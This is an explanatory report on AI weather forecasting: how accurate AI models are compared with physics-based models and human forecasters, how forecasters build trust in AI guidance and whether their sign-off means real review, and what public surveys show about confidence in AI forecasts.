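Forecasters have a better record on intensity, the strength of a storm's winds. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official intensity forecasts beat every model at 12 and 96 hours and roughly matched the best model, DeepMind's, at other lead times. The center separately evaluates forecasts of rapid intensification, when a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. It is among the hardest things to forecast and the most dangerous to miss. Cangialosi and colleagues found that forecasters detected more of these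 episodes from 2023 to 2025 than the real-time guidance did, and had a higher critical success index (another name for the threat score). Most of that period came before the center used AI models, so this is stronger evidence that forecasters beat older guidance than that they beat AI.

Through early September 2026, DeepMind's intensity forecasts were again about as accurate as the official ones. An automated blend that weights models by past performance and corrects their biases was more accurate than either. A similar product matched the rain forecasters in 2012.

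### Where AI models fall short

In 2025, ECMWF's AI model forecast hurricane intensity less accurately than a baseline that assumes a storm will behave like past storms, because it made strong storms far too weak. ECMWF's physics-based model also had little or no skill at forecasting intensity that year, so the weakness was not unique to AI. In August 2026, ECMWF added a correction that cut the AI model's intensity error by a factor of three in tests on the 2025 season, according to Local 10. So far the correction applies only to the single forecast, not the ensemble. When an error is this regular, software can correct it in every forecast, and a forecaster correcting storms one at a time has little to add.

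Unprecedented weather is harder to correct this way. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested three leading AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, against ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. For each land grid cell outside Antarctica and each calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind from 1979 to 2017, the period that supplied most of the models' training data. They then collected every case in 2020 that broke one of those records: 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind, though one heatwave could break records in many neighbouring cells.

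Most of the AI models were more accurate than the physics-based model over all days, but in record-breaking cases the physics-based model had smaller errors at almost every lead time. The gap was widest for short-range forecasts, the ones closest to a decision about a warning. The AI models underestimated both the heat of hot records and the cold of cold ones, and their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme values in the training data. They found the same pattern for 2018.

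Judging forecasts only on days that turned out to be extreme has a known flaw called the forecaster's dilemma. Someone who predicted a record every day would look excellent on those days, because the test would leave out the false alarms. Zhang and colleagues therefore also counted false alarms and ran another test on cases where the forecasts had predicted a record, and the physics-based model still performed better.

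The study leaves out rain and snow, and it covers only AI models that produce single forecasts and are several years older than those that services ran in 2026. Zhang and colleagues expect ensemble AI models to have similar trouble, since these learn from the same historical data, but they didn't test any, and they didn't test forecasters either. Their results do suggest which edits could be useful, because the errors tend to go in a predictable direction. When an AI model predicts a temperature close to the local record, a forecaster has reason to suspect that the true value could be more extreme, and to look at a physics-based model. Comparing several AI models would help less, because the ones in the study tended to miss the same records.

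### The New York blizzard of February 2026

Forecasters had a chance to catch such an error when a blizzard hit the northeastern United States on 22 and 23 February 2026. Simon (2026) said on the radio, in *AI and weather forecasts*, that the storm exposed the shortcomings of AI forecasting. The GFS had forecast heavy snow several days ahead, while AI forecasts were less certain. New York's Central Park got about 20 inches.

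A fuller comparison suggests less of a divide between AI and physics-based models. According to The Eyewall's *Recapping the mammoth Blizzard of 2026* (2026), ECMWF's physics-based model also predicted far too little precipitation and was still doing badly six hours before the heaviest snow. ECMWF's AI model did somewhat better. It had shown a strong signal on the Tuesday before the storm, lost it that night and didn't fully recover it until Friday. NOAA's AI model did about as well as the GFS. The storm broke the snowfall record in Providence, Rhode Island, by nine inches, but it was only the ninth biggest on record in Manhattan, so a lack of precedent can't explain all the doubt about New York.

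The forecasters caught only part of the error, and they caught it late. Claims Journal's *AI Got Beat by Traditional Models in Forecasting NYC's Blizzard* (2026) reports that many of them waited until Friday afternoon to say that parts of New York could get more than a foot of snow. The GFS was right, but they distrusted it because of its past performance and because no other model predicted such a severe storm. Forecasters look for such outliers as a standard part of their review.

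Forecasters had a reasonable motive for waiting. David Stark, a forecaster at the office responsible for New York City, said his colleagues don't like to issue early warnings that may prove unnecessary. The GFS overstated the threat in parts of the Mid-Atlantic, so trusting it everywhere would have caused some false alarms. By Friday the forecasters were warning of more snow than ECMWF's physics-based model supported, which means they hadn't simply followed the model with the best reputation. But Claims Journal and The Eyewall don't compare the official snowfall forecasts with the model guidance place by place, and without that comparison nobody can calculate a skill score for the human contribution.

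### When an adjustment helps

A forecaster's edit reduces the squared error only if it has the same sign as the correction the guidance needed and is less than twice as large. If *e* is the needed correction and *a* is the forecaster's, the squared error is *e*² without the edit and (*e* − *a*)² with it. If the valley town needed a correction of −3 degrees, any edit between 0 and −6 would have helped, and −3 would have removed the error entirely. If it needed −0.5, the forecaster's usual two-degree cut would have turned an error of 0.5 degrees into one of 1.5.

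Forecasters can improve a forecast a lot when the guidance is badly wrong, but very little when it is nearly right. As guidance improves, more of their edits will be to forecasts that needed almost no correction, and adjustments that used to help can start to make forecasts worse. For example, a forecaster may have been right for years to lower the forecast temperature by two degrees on every clear night. Once the service installs a better statistical correction that already does this, the same adjustment makes the forecast too cold.

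Human adjustment can help most when a forecaster has information that the guidance lacks, such as a fresh satellite picture or news of a failed sensor. Novak and colleagues say it can also help in unusual weather, where statistical correction has few past cases to draw on. Based on their experience at the Weather Prediction Center, they recommend that forecasters start from the best available guidance and change it only when confidence is high. They also want forecasters to see quickly how their edits turned out. Without that feedback, forecasters may remember the edits that caught a storm and forget the ones they made on ordinary days.

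Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) explain in *Forecasting*, a general review that covers subjects from retail sales to epidemics, that combining forecasts is more valuable when they come from diverse methods, so that their errors are not highly correlated. Suppose two unbiased forecasts each have a mean squared error of 4. If their errors are uncorrelated, averaging the forecasts reduces the mean squared error to 2. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging barely helps, reducing it only to 3.8.

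A forecaster who starts with the AI forecast and adjusts it slightly will usually share most of its error. Combining her forecast with the AI's would improve accuracy more if she made hers before seeing the AI's.

### Keeping human and AI judgements apart

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI system each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides. This amounts to a majority vote among three judges that skips the third vote when the first two match.

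Suppose a service has to decide each night whether to issue a frost warning. The AI model makes the right choice on 90% of nights and each of two forecasters on 80%, and their errors are independent. The second forecaster decides whenever the first disagrees with the AI. The first forecaster and the AI are both right on 72% of nights. They disagree on 26%, and the second forecaster decides 80% of those correctly, which adds 20.8%. The service therefore makes the right choice on 92.8% of nights, more than the AI or either forecaster would alone.

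Berger and colleagues compared the tree with the more common arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then makes the final decision. They used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. None of the datasets involved weather. They calculated the tree's results by pairing people who had judged the same cases without AI help, rather than testing it with live teams.

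The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points. The difference came from how each arrangement handled disagreement. When the AI contradicted a person and was right, the person adopted its answer only 34% of the time. An independent second person, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with the AI in 71% of such cases.

When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than the advice arrangement. People who saw bad advice that contradicted them rejected it 80% of the time, while the independent second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. When the AI was right, the tree was about 10 points more accurate. The tree was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

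Applying this to forecasting would take some care, because the people in the study could judge a photograph or a news headline on their own, while a forecaster with no model has very little to go on five days ahead. In one dataset, on fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time, the tree sometimes did worse than AI advice with an explanation. The tree would better suit a yes-or-no decision about the next few hours, with forecasters using observations and physics-based guidance to decide before they open the AI forecast. Even then, the forecasters' errors wouldn't be fully independent of the AI's, since physics-based and AI models usually start from the same analysis.

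Using the tree would also take more staff, because it required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. A service could provide that person for one frost warning a night, but not for the temperatures in an app.

Unprecedented weather would be the hardest test. Under the assumptions of the frost example, the tree beats a lone forecaster only if the AI is right more than half the time. Suppose the AI is right on only 30% of record-breaking nights, while each forecaster is still right on 80%. The tree's accuracy then falls to about 74%, so the service would do better to let one forecaster decide.

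## How forecasters decide whether to rely on AI guidance

A forecaster who reviews AI guidance has to judge how far to trust it before deciding what to change. She may trust it too much and approve its errors, or trust it too little and replace good numbers with worse ones. In the valley town, the first mistake leaves 1°C in the app on a night that falls to −2°C, and the second changes a correct 1°C to −1°C. A label saying that a meteorologist checked the forecast would be accurate in both cases, even though both forecasts were wrong.

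How much a forecaster should trust a model can also depend on what it is predicting. WeatherNation reported that the first version of NOAA's AI global model improved hurricane track forecasts but made intensity forecasts worse. A forecaster who learned to trust its track forecasts would be wrong to trust its wind speed forecasts as much.

### What forecasters want to know

The most detailed study of how forecasters judge AI guidance is Cains, Wirz and colleagues' *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (2024). Between October 2021 and May 2022, they interviewed 16 National Weather Service forecasters, each from a different local office, for about an hour and a half apiece.

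Before the interview, each forecaster rated 20 attributes of guidance as essential, useful or unnecessary, once for learning a new tool and once for using it on shift. At least half of them rated seven attributes essential both times. They wanted to compare the guidance with observations, interact with it, and look up the inputs behind a particular output. They also wanted to know which variables went into it, how accurate it was, how it compared with other guidance, and in what circumstances it failed.

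Forecasters' other needs depended on the situation. While learning a tool, they wanted to know how it produced its output and what data it was trained on, and most wanted to see its predictions for past cases. On shift, they cared more about whether the tool agreed with similar guidance and whether its forecast had changed between runs. One forecaster wanted the detailed explanation in pre-season training, but not necessarily on the day of a severe storm.

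In the interview, each forecaster examined one of two unfamiliar prototypes, which made predictions up to 36 hours ahead. Seven saw a model that gave the probability of hail at least an inch across. Nine saw one that predicted storm type (rotating supercells, organised lines or disorganised storms). Forecasters find storm type hard to predict, and it matters because each type brings different hazards. Each participant rated the prototype's trustworthiness from 0 to 10 after a short introduction, worked through six further pieces of information while thinking aloud, and rated it again.

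The first ratings ranged from 2 to 8, and three of the seven forecasters who saw the hail model declined to give one because they knew too little. The final ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9, and most were 7 or higher. Accuracy figures increased trust for 14 of the 16 forecasters, and an explanation of the technique did so for 13. Learning who had developed the model increased trust for 11, partly because the teams included people with forecasting experience. The other five said it made no difference.

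The developers of the storm-type model had trained it on output from one physics-based model and then applied it to another. When forecasters learned this and saw the results, four trusted the model more, three did not change their view and two trusted it less. The doubts were reasonable, since ECMWF's AI ensemble later performed worse when it started from the data of an upgraded physics-based system.

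These ratings show that information can raise forecasters' trust, but not that the trust was calibrated. Cains and colleagues didn't include a deliberately poor model, so their study doesn't show whether the same kind of presentation would have raised trust in one. The forecasters were cautious about their own ratings. One whose rating rose from 2 to 8 still said they would need personal experience with the guidance before trusting it further.

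### How trust develops with use

Cains and colleagues conclude that forecasters come to trust guidance gradually, in three phases that can overlap. They first check whether a new tool's output makes sense to them. They then study the tool away from the forecast desk, looking at past cases and where it fails. Finally, they watch how it performs in real weather and may begin to use it. One forecaster described building up a mental "catalog or library" of which models do well in which situations.

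A catalogue of a model's tendencies lets a forecaster correct for them, but it can also mislead her. Before the New York blizzard of February 2026, many forecasters discounted the GFS, partly because of its past performance, but it correctly predicted the heavy snow.

The catalogue also goes out of date when a model changes. ECMWF replaced its first operational AI model within 15 months. A forecaster who studied its frost forecasts in April 2025 and April 2026 would have had two seasons of experience with a model that was out of date by June. One forecaster in the study said that once they trust a model, the details of how it works matter less. That saves time, but an upgrade is a good reason to ask about the details again.

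### Openness to AI and fear of replacement

*National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters’ Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024) covers what forecasters thought of AI more generally. The 29 forecasters interviewed, from October 2021 to July 2023, include the same 16 forecasters. The other 13 reviewed AI guidance for coastal fog from December 2022 onwards. The two papers address different questions, but their agreement is weaker evidence because their samples overlap.

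None of the 29 interviewees opposed using AI in forecasting. Some were enthusiastic and others had reservations, which became more common in the later interviews. Wirz and colleagues warn that opponents may have declined to be interviewed or kept their objections to themselves.

Many of the forecasters interviewed feared that AI would replace them or remove them from the forecasting process. One expected it to take over much of the job, while another had heard colleagues predict full automation but didn't share their pessimism. Forecasters who had this fear still said they would use whatever gave the public the best service. Someone whose job is at stake might look for faults in the software, or change its forecasts to show that a person is needed. The interviews recorded only what forecasters said about AI, so they can't show whether this happens.

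The interviewers also tested whether the words "AI" and "machine learning" put forecasters off. They randomly assigned 12 of the 29 to a version that called the prototype "new guidance" until near the end. When these forecasters learned what it was, none said they thought less of it, and some became more interested. One admitted they would probably assume a machine-learning product was better, but recognised that this wasn't the right way to think about it. Cains and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the two versions in the trust ratings of their 16 forecasters. With so few people, a modest effect in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed.

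### Newer evidence

The interviews predate the AI forecasting systems that weather services now run. The last interview took place 19 months before ECMWF's model became operational and more than two years before NOAA launched its own suite on 17 December 2025 (ForecastWatch, *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models*, 2026). The storm-type and hail prototypes interpreted the output of physics-based models, whereas the newer systems compute the weather themselves.

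In spring 2024, forecasters and researchers compared three newer global AI models with the GFS at NOAA's Hazardous Weather Testbed, where they test experimental products. McGovern (2025) summarises the results in *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts*. Participants rated each model's forecasts for seven days ahead. The GFS had the highest average rating and was the best model on 11 of 20 days. Google's GraphCast was best on 4 days, and its average rating did not differ significantly from the GFS's. The other two AI models, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet, received lower ratings.

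Participants preferred the GFS more often than it scored better on objective measures. McGovern suggests they liked its more realistic detail, which makes sense because training AI models on mean squared error rewards smooth forecasts. The participants may have undervalued AI forecasts that were more accurate overall, or they may have seen something useful that the scores did not measure. They also judged the forecasts against the GFS's own analysis, which may have favoured the GFS. McGovern directs a US research institute on trustworthy AI for weather and also advises Brightband, a company that makes AI weather forecasts.

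ECMWF's developers write in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* that forecasters want physically plausible output and recognisable weather patterns as well as good scores. To help build trust, they present the record snowfall on the US Gulf Coast in January 2025, which their AI model predicted ten days ahead, earlier than ECMWF's physics-based model did. However, a case chosen by a model's developers can't show how often the model misses such storms.

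Plausibility is also a poor test of forecasts for the most dangerous weather. AI models have tended to underestimate record heat, so their map of an unprecedented heatwave may look more familiar than an accurate one would, and a forecaster who compares it with her experience could find it more convincing.

Forecasters can learn more about a model by following it every day. At the German weather service, forecasters compared the new AI model AICON with other models almost daily before it became operational, mostly for Germany and central Europe up to three days ahead. According to *AICON* (2026), the service wanted to give them time to learn the model's properties and build trust, and to use their feedback in developing it. The forecasters thought AICON predicted precipitation as well as the service's physics-based model, although it underestimated the highest amounts in a few extreme situations,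 as other models did. The service didn't measure the forecasters' trust or whether they later used the model well.

The US National Hurricane Center also began with a trial period. Wallace Hogsett, a science officer at NOAA, said the center and its partners tested AI tools thoroughly before using them for decisions (WFSU, 2026). Forecasters then brought the tools into their work during the 2025 season as they gained experience. This resembles the gradual process that Cains and colleagues describe, though the account comes from an official.

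*Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology* (2026) draws on 18 interviews with meteorologists from 2025 and 2026. At least five of them worked for AI weather start-ups or researched AI at NOAA, so they may see AI guidance differently from forecasters on shift. The paper also notes that many of the technology-company teams behind the first wave of global AI models in 2022 had no meteorologist. Forecasters who trusted the earlier prototypes partly because of the developers' experience would have had less reason to trust those models.

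### Explanations for forecasters

An explanation could help forecasters if it showed them when a model was likely to be wrong. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model*, designed an interface to explain a Korean model that predicts rain up to six hours ahead from radar images. The group had already presented the study at a conference in 2023, according to KAIST, the Korean university where most of them work.

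After meetings with meteorologists, the researchers chose three explanations. The first showed how accurate the model had been in similar weather, such as thunderstorms or monsoon fronts. The second was a heat map of the parts of the radar image that had most influenced the prediction. The third showed the model's confidence at each point.

The researchers first had to correct the model's confidence figures. If a model assigns 90% confidence to its predictions at 100 locations and only 60 are right, its confidence is 30 percentage points too high. The expected calibration error averages such gaps over all confidence levels. For forecasts six hours ahead, the average gap was 32 percentage points. The researchers reduced it by dividing the model's raw scores by a number, called a temperature, before converting them into probabilities. For example, if two possible outcomes score 4 and 0, the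 first gets a probability of 98%. Dividing both scores by 2 lowers this to 88% without changing which outcome the model predicts. The researchers fitted a temperature to each location on the map, which cut the average gap to 0.3 percentage points at six hours, but only from 23 to 17 at four hours.

Four forecasters from Korea's weather agency then tried three versions of the interface and answered questions on a five-point scale. They trusted the two versions with explanations more than the one that showed only the prediction. But they found the heat map hard to understand, and they thought they were unlikely to use the heat map or the confidence display in practice because they often have to decide quickly.

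According to the paper's abstract, explanations "increase decision utility and user trust". Four people's opinions are weak evidence for this, and the researchers didn't measure whether anyone made better decisions. Higher trust also wasn't always the right result. The model predicts rain at each point mostly from radar data within about 150 km. Rain moving at 60 km/h covers that distance in two and a half hours, so the researchers suspect that predictions from about three hours ahead are guesses. The model's threat score for heavy rain fell from 0.43 at one hour to 0.07 at six hours. A good explanation should therefore have made forecasters trust the later predictions less, which would lower its score in a survey where higher trust counts as success.

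Members of the same group also developed a tool that finds past cases the model processed in a similar way (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models*). The tool fits the American forecasters' wish to examine past cases and may be quicker to understand than a heat map.

Nesta, a British innovation foundation, held a workshop with the Met Office in which climate experts rated how much they trusted answers to a question about flooding and extreme heat in London by the 2050s. Each answer was labelled as coming from AI, human experts or an unspecified source. The experts also highlighted up to three pieces of information in each answer that had influenced them. According to Nesta's *Building trustworthy AI tools for climate scientists*, they were more likely to trust answers with sources they recognised, such as a named scientist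 or peer-reviewed research, and they trusted AI answers less when those answers cited no sources.

The missing sources could explain the lower trust, so this doesn't show that the experts objected to AI itself. Nesta, which is building an AI tool for climate scientists, doesn't report how many experts took part or what scores they gave. The experts highlighted detail, relevance and credibility more often than accuracy, whereas accuracy figures raised the trust of nearly all the weather forecasters in the American interviews. This difference may be due as much to the kind of question as to the people, because a forecaster can check a frost forecast the next morning but nobody can yet check a claim about the 2050s.

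### Whether a sign-off means that someone checked

A weather service can require a forecaster to sign off every AI forecast, but her signature does not prove that she checked it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a quick approval does not count as human review. Automation bias could lead even a conscientious forecaster to approve errors, because she has little reason to look closely at forecasts that are usually right.

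Over-reliance came up as a worry in the interviews by Wirz and colleagues. One forecaster thought that people could easily come to trust AI tools and then use them in situations outside the tools' training data. None of the studies described above measured how often forecasters approve a wrong AI forecast. Cains and colleagues call for research comparing what forecasters say with what they do in training and on shift.

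In tests by Berger and colleagues in other fields, people were more likely to reject good AI advice than to accept bad AI advice when it contradicted their own judgement. These results are a rough guide to how forecasters might behave. Forecasters might respond differently, particularly if they saw the AI forecast before forming their own view.

Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center had good reason to follow Google DeepMind's hurricane model in 2026, given its record. Staying close to an AI forecast is therefore not evidence of automation bias. To detect that bias, a weather service would need to look at what forecasters do when the model is wrong.

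Suppose two forecasters each sign off 1,000 forecasts, 50 of which contain a serious error, and each changes 100 of the forecasts. The first changes 40 bad forecasts and 60 good ones, catching 80% of the errors. The second changes 5 bad forecasts and 95 good ones, catching 10%, which is no better than choosing forecasts at random. Because their sign-off and editing rates are identical, the service can tell them apart only by scoring their edits.

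Better models could make human oversight harder. If a forecaster reviews 50 forecasts per shift and 5% have serious errors, she will see about two or three errors each shift. If only 0.2% do, she will see about one every ten shifts. She could approve every forecast unread and be right 99.8% of the time, so neither she nor her manager might notice that she had stopped checking.

Loss of skill is a slower danger, and the interview studies can't show it because each forecaster was interviewed only once. Forecasters learn a model's weaknesses by using it repeatedly and comparing it with observations. One forecaster interviewed by Wirz and colleagues expected that forecasters would spend much less time studying guidance within a decade or two. If that happens, they might lose the knowledge they need to notice a bad forecast.

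Whether a loss of skill matters depends on which skills forecasters lose. They need to recognise when the AI forecast has gone wrong and produce a better one, perhaps during record-breaking weather or after a computer failure. Those occasions are rare, so forecasters would get little practice at the skills they needed most. They may not need to work out every temperature by hand, just as they don't need to solve the model's equations.

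### Training, time and independent judgement

Human review can still be useful, because weather services can choose how to train forecasters, how much time to give them and when to show them the AI forecast.

Forecasters in both interview studies wanted more training, and some of their beliefs show why it could help. Several wrongly thought that AI models continually learn from their mistakes. Wirz and colleagues point out that developers usually train a model once and retrain it only occasionally. A forecaster who didn't know this might see a model miss a frost on Monday and assume that the problem had been corrected by Tuesday. Another forecaster thought that AI forecasts were free of human bias, although people had labelled the training images for the storm-type model. Training could correct these misconceptions and let forecasters practise on cases where the model failed, but neither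 study tested whether it helps them catch errors.

Time is a more difficult problem, because the services that adopt AI often hope to save time. The Korean forecasters doubted that they would use explanations that took effort to understand. Many of the American forecasters hoped that AI would leave them more time to talk to emergency managers and the public. That may well be a better use of their time than checking temperatures, but it won't improve the checking, so a service that wants both has to reserve time for review.

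There is more evidence for making an independent judgement first, though it comes from fields other than weather forecasting. The hybrid confirmation tree, which keeps human and AI judgements separate at first, was more accurate overall than showing people the AI's advice. A forecaster predicting tonight's frost could do something similar by writing down her own estimate from the observations, say −1°C, before opening the AI forecast. If the AI forecast is 1°C, the difference gives her a reason to find out which is wrong. If she had seen 1°C first, she might have accepted it as reasonable.

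She could do this for only a few important short-range forecasts each night, but it would leave a useful record. By comparing her first estimate, the AI forecast and the version she issued with the actual temperature, the service could see whether she tends to abandon her own estimate for the AI's when the AI is wrong. Over several years, the first estimates would also show whether she was losing her skill.

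## What surveys show about public confidence in AI forecasts

A forecaster can follow an AI model for months before deciding how much to rely on it. A gardener who sees a forecast of 1°C on her phone probably doesn't know what kind of model produced it. If a pollster asks whether she would trust an AI forecast, she has to answer mostly from what she has heard about AI.

In polls, British adults have been warier of AI forecasts than of physics-based ones, and more Americans have preferred human meteorologists than have preferred algorithms. The size of the British gap depends a good deal on how one counts people with no opinion. The published figures don't show whether a forecaster's review would narrow that gap.

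### The Met Office survey

The largest survey, led by Edward Pope of the Met Office for the journal *Artificial Intelligence for the Earth Systems*, covered more than 6,000 UK adults. Respondents rated how confident they would be using physics-based and AI forecasts for everyday and high-stakes decisions, and how accurate they thought each type was for daily and severe weather. According to the Met Office, about 80% would be confident making decisions with physics-based forecasts and about 40% with AI forecasts. About 78% thought physics-based forecasts were accurate, while about 45% expected AI forecasts to be.

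In a random sample of 6,000, chance would rarely shift a percentage by much more than one point, so it doesn't explain gaps of 33 and 40 points. It is harder to tell what people had in mind when they answered.

The Met Office reports roughly the same percentages for everyday and important decisions, and for daily and severe weather. One might expect people to be choosier about a forecast when an evacuation depends on it, and the AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested lost their advantage in record-breaking weather. If respondents had known this, they would probably have rated AI lower for severe weather than for daily weather. Many may have been expressing a general attitude to AI.

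The survey's question about decisions measures trust more closely than its question about accuracy, because it is about whether people would depend on the forecast. Slightly fewer people were confident making decisions based on AI forecasts (40%) than expected those forecasts to be accurate (45%), while the two figures for physics-based forecasts were almost equal. This may mean that some people expected AI forecasts to be accurate but still didn't want to act on them. However, the difference is small and the published figures are rounded.

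In TechRadar's *most of us still won't trust an AI weather forecast*, 87.7% of respondents were confident in physics-based forecasts and 49.4% in machine-learning ones. For physics-based forecasts, 30% were "very confident", compared with 11% for machine-learning ones. Neither TechRadar nor the Met Office explains why these totals are higher than 80% and 40%.

Leaving out people who answered "don't know" could explain the difference between the two figures for AI forecasts, 40% and 49.4%. If a fifth of respondents had no view, the 40% who were confident would be 50% of the rest. But for the same method to turn 80% into 87.7%, about 9% would need to have had no view on physics-based forecasts, and under 1% answered "don't know" to the accuracy question. TechRadar may instead have used figures for one kind of decision, or counted a weaker answer as confident. The gap between AI and physics-based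 forecasts is similar in both pairs of figures, at 38 points in one and 40 in the other. The choice of figures matters more for the headline, because 49.4% is almost half and some of the remaining people may have had no opinion.

### People with no opinion

The Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts* reports that about a fifth of respondents didn't know how accurate AI forecasts would be. To see how much this matters, one can recalculate the percentages for people who did have a view:

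share among people with a view = share who said "accurate" ÷ (1 − share who said "don't know")

For AI forecasts this is 0.45 ÷ 0.80, or about 56%. For physics-based forecasts, assuming 1% answered "don't know", it is 0.78 ÷ 0.99, or about 79%.

| Answer about accuracy | Physics-based forecasts | AI forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | about 78% | about 45% |
| Don't know | under 1% | about 20% |
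| Any other answer | about 21% | about 35% |
| Accurate, among people with a view | about 79% | about 56% |

The gap therefore shrinks from 33 points to about 23. The "any other answer" row is the remainder after subtraction, so it could include people who chose a neutral answer as well as those who expected AI forecasts to be inaccurate.

This calculation assumes that the undecided people would eventually split the same way as everyone else. They might not, but even if every one of them came to think AI forecasts were accurate, the AI figure would rise to 65%, still 13 points below the physics-based one. Lack of an opinion can therefore explain at most about 60% of the original gap. The rest comes from people who had a view and were less favourable to AI.

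A weather service would need to treat these two groups differently. A season of results might change the minds of people who don't know how accurate AI forecasts are, but people who think machines shouldn't be in charge of warnings might accept those results and still object.

Pope interprets the findings as "rational scepticism". He says physics-based models have decades of forecasts behind them, while AI forecasts aren't routinely available to the public. This explanation is reasonable, but the Met Office gives no figure for how many respondents had used an AI forecast. Some may have done so unknowingly, since any app can use ECMWF's openly available AI output. Most people have also seen physics-based forecasts without knowing what produced them, so when they call those forecasts accurate, they are presumably thinking of the app or the television bulletin.

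### Human meteorologists or algorithms

For *Weather Forecasts* (2025), YouGov asked 1,100 American adults between 10 and 12 December whether human meteorologists or algorithms were more reliable at forecasting the weather accurately. Of those polled, 28% chose meteorologists, 5% chose algorithms, 45% said both were equally accurate, and 22% weren't sure. The margin of error was 3.9 percentage points.

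More than five times as many respondents preferred meteorologists to algorithms as preferred algorithms to meteorologists. But half thought algorithms were at least as accurate as meteorologists, counting those who rated the two equally.

The question didn't mention AI. A physics-based model is also an algorithm, so respondents were comparing people with computers in general, whereas the Met Office compared two kinds of computer model. The question also offered no option for a meteorologist who uses an algorithm, which is how weather services make most forecasts that involve a person. A respondent who pictured a forecaster studying model output could reasonably have chosen "human meteorologists" or "both".

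The question also has no single correct answer, since any of the three answers could be right for some kind of forecast. In the 2025 hurricane season, for example, whether forecasters or the best AI model did better depended on what they were predicting and how far ahead.

People over 65 were the most likely to choose meteorologists (34%) and the least likely to choose algorithms (2%). Among those aged 30 to 44, the figures were 22% and 9%. Each age group contained only 200 to 315 people, so these differences are less certain than the overall result.

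The same share of Democrats and Republicans, 30%, chose meteorologists, but 44% of Democrats and only 22% of Republicans called the National Weather Service "very trustworthy". Few in either party called the agency untrustworthy. Still, respect for human forecasters seems partly separate from trust in the agency that employs them. A disclosure label that names the agency might therefore affect some readers differently from one that mentions only a meteorologist.

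YouGov also asked people to rate the sources they used. Among app users, 91% called the forecasts very or somewhat accurate, compared with 93% of television viewers. Television forecasts usually have a visible presenter, while no one individually reviews most of the numbers in an app before users see them. The difference would probably be larger if people strongly marked down forecasts for lacking a visible human. The comparison is rough, because different people use each source and meteorologists work on some app forecasts. It is still a useful check on people's answers about hypothetical products, because it covers products they know.

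### Familiarity and time

If people doubt AI because it is unfamiliar, their doubts should fade as they get used to it. YouGov had asked the same question about meteorologists and algorithms two and a half years earlier. In its *Weather Forecasts* (2023), an April poll of 1,000 US adults, 25% chose human meteorologists, 10% chose algorithms, 37% chose both equally and 28% weren't sure.

Between the two polls, the share who thought algorithms more reliable fell by half, a drop of five points. This probably reflects a real change in the answers, because chance would usually move that figure by no more than about three points. That threshold is based on the size of each sample after weighting, estimated from the polls' margins of error. The eight-point rise in "both equally" is also larger than chance would usually produce, but the three-point rise for meteorologists is not.

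People had become more willing to give an answer, and most of the shift was towards rating the two equally. This doesn't look like growing hostility to computers or growing enthusiasm for them. Two polls can't establish a trend, and YouGov drew both samples from its volunteer panel using slightly different selection methods. The word "algorithm" may also have picked up new associations between 2023 and 2025.

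The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a US research centre, reports a similar result outside weather forecasting. People viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they believed AI science was causing unintended consequences. Researchers checked whether AI's novelty could explain these views, but the views did not improve significantly from 2024 to 2025, even as AI became more common in everyday life.

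This study was about the people who develop AI, and its participants did not judge any forecasts. Reading more about AI or using it to write emails also gives people no evidence of how well it predicts frost. General exposure to AI may therefore do little to raise confidence in AI forecasts, though experience with the forecasts themselves could still help. The Met Office plans to repeat its survey, and Pope has previously studied how experience changes people's beliefs about forecast accuracy.

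What people mean by "AI" may change too. Higgs (2026), writing for the University of Reading, argues that the public now associates AI closely with chatbots such as ChatGPT, which differ greatly from the systems weather scientists are building. If he is right, some people who hear "AI forecast" will imagine typing a question into a chatbot, and may think of errors like the invented towns on the National Weather Service's map. Their caution would be a sensible response to a different technology.

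### Support for AI in forecasting

People can doubt AI forecasts and still want forecasters to use AI. *The Trust Deficit* (White, 2026), a set of slides for a workshop on AI and climate, cites figures from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, showing that 74% of Americans said AI should play at least a small role in weather forecasting. Half said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned.

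If the same people answered both questions, at least 24% of them must have been more concerned than excited and still have wanted AI to play some part in forecasting, since 74% and 50% add up to 124%. These views are compatible because "at least a small role" could describe the wishes of someone who expects a meteorologist to make every final decision, as well as someone who wants full automation. The 74% therefore doesn't contradict the Met Office's 40%, which came from asking people in another country whether they would act on an AI forecast.

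A third survey, identified only as WW25, asked about several possible uses of AI. For each task, respondents answered separate questions about how much they would support using AI, how confident they were that it could do the task accurately, and how confident they were that it would put people's safety and well-being first. Bitterman's *Preliminary analysis of AI quesions from WW25* is a first look at the data, and Bitterman says more analysis will follow.

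The question about safety is unusual and important because it covers care for the people affected. The Met Office's and YouGov's questions about forecasts covered only confidence and accuracy. People who think AI is accurate but indifferent to whether anyone gets hurt may not trust its forecasts more when its accuracy scores improve. They might trust them more if a forecaster is involved, provided they believe the forecaster cares. Bitterman's survey could show how many people hold this view, but it would take another study to show that a forecaster's involvement changes their minds.

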